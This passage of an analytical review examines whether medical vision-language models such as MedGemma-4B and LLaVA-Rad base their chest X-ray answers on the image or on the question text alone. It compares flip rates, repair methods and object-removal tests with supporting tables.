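| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
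| MedGemma-4B, original | PadChest | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 trained | PadChest | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | PadChest | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | PadChest | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | PadChest | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

On PadChest, the original LLaVA-Rad flipped on 1.5% of questions, but 98.5% of its answers were in the Dangerous group. Across the ten rows, the flip rate and the Dangerous share have a correlation of −0.89. Some of that is built into the definitions, because a question that flips can't count as Dangerous. Comparing the flip rate with *all* answers that stay the same without the image avoids this problem and still gives a correlation of about −0.83. But the correlation weakens to about −0.5 when the two most extreme rows, both from PadChest,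 are removed.

The PadChest rows warrant caution. If removing the image changes the answer to a yes/no question, exactly one of the two answers is right. The original MedGemma was right on only 6.2% of its Ideal questions and 0.2% of its Fragile ones, so without the image it would have been right on nearly all of them. Over the whole set, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 98% without the X-ray and 42.3% with it. Most of the answers must have been predictable from the questions alone, and the images must have misled the model.

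The entropy study offers a possible explanation. It used a PadChest set of the same name and size, and the original MedGemma was right on 78.7% of it. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that PadChest files store brightness as 16-bit values, which they rescaled before converting the images to the 8-bit format the model expects. If the earlier study skipped the rescaling, the models may have received badly degraded X-rays.

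The MIMIC-CXR rows are small but easier to interpret. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a perfect model that can only guess without the image would keep about half of its answers when the image is removed. An answer that stays the same may still be correct and based on the image, so the label "Dangerous" is too harsh for a single answer. The original MedGemma kept 55.1% of its answers, close to the half expected of a perfect model. The fully trained version kept 80.6%, which is much harder to explain without reliance on the text.

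Neither confidence nor entropy can be used to identify answers that don't depend on the image. In the PadChest results, these answers (the Dangerous group) had lower entropy than the Fragile group, whose answers do depend on the image. Withholding uncertain answers would therefore tend to remove Fragile answers and keep Dangerous ones.

An answer can also stay the same while the image affects its probability. In LLaVA-Rad's PadChest results, removing the image usually shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. Comparing the margins with and without the image reveals this shift. Wani and colleagues make a similar comparison on general photos. They record the probability of "yes" for a blank image and check whether changes to the real image move the probability towards that value.

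#### Comparing the repairs

Comparing the repairs of MedGemma-4B shows why the check is necessary. The first two rows come from the PSF-Med study and the others from the four-way classification. The two sources used different MIMIC-CXR questions, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Repair | Questions with a flip | Answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Setting feature 3818 to zero | 15.6% → 10.8% | 66.4% → 63.1% |
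| Rewriting the question to a template | 15.6% → 12.4% | 66.4% → 65.9% |
| Training layers 15–19 | 42.9% → 20.4% | 55.1% → 65.3% |
| Training all layers | 42.9% → 4.1% | 55.1% → 80.6% |

Training removed the most flips but increased the share of answers that stay the same without the image. The two simpler repairs removed fewer flips but didn't increase that share. Training doesn't always increase it either, since fine-tuning LLaVA-Rad lowered it from 79.5% to 67.9% on MIMIC-CXR.

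Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency during training only when the model's answer differs from the one it gives from the text alone. That would withhold the reward from many correct answers, because the text-only answer is often right. Training on pairs of X-rays that need opposite answers to the same question would avoid this, since the model couldn't get both right from the question alone.

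### When the object is gone but the answer stays

A model can pass the blank-image test and still not depend on what the question asks about. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) show this in *Seeing without Looking*, which tests seven open models on POPE's questions about objects in photos. Without an image, the models' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to chance, so they clearly needed the photo. Yet randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B.

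The team then removed the object from photos that did contain it by blacking out its exact shape, blacking out the whole box around it, or having an image generator replace it with something unrelated.

| What happened to the object | Share of "yes" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% to 99% |
| Outline blacked out | 67% to 94% |
| Box blacked out | 44% to 84% |
| Replaced by another object (six models) | 27% to 63% |

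Blacking out the outline is a weak test because a dog-shaped black patch is still evidence of a dog. The lower figures for blacking out the box fit that explanation. Replacing the object is a stronger test because the correct answer should then be "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, probably because the rest of the scene made the object likely. A few of these answers might be correct if the photo contained a second example of the object.

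Removing the object lowered the margin even when the answer remained "yes". Lan and colleagues found that margins after a replacement were smaller than with the original photo but still clearly larger than with no image. The object and its surroundings both supported the answer, and the surroundings alone were often enough to support it.

Checking a repair by swapping in a different X-ray changes the whole image, so if the answer changes, the cause could be the finding, the patient's size or a text label in the corner. Xiong and colleagues edited out only the finding, which tests whether the answer depends on it, as a clinician would want to know. After a repair, the answer should stay the same when someone rewords the question and change when they remove the finding from the image.
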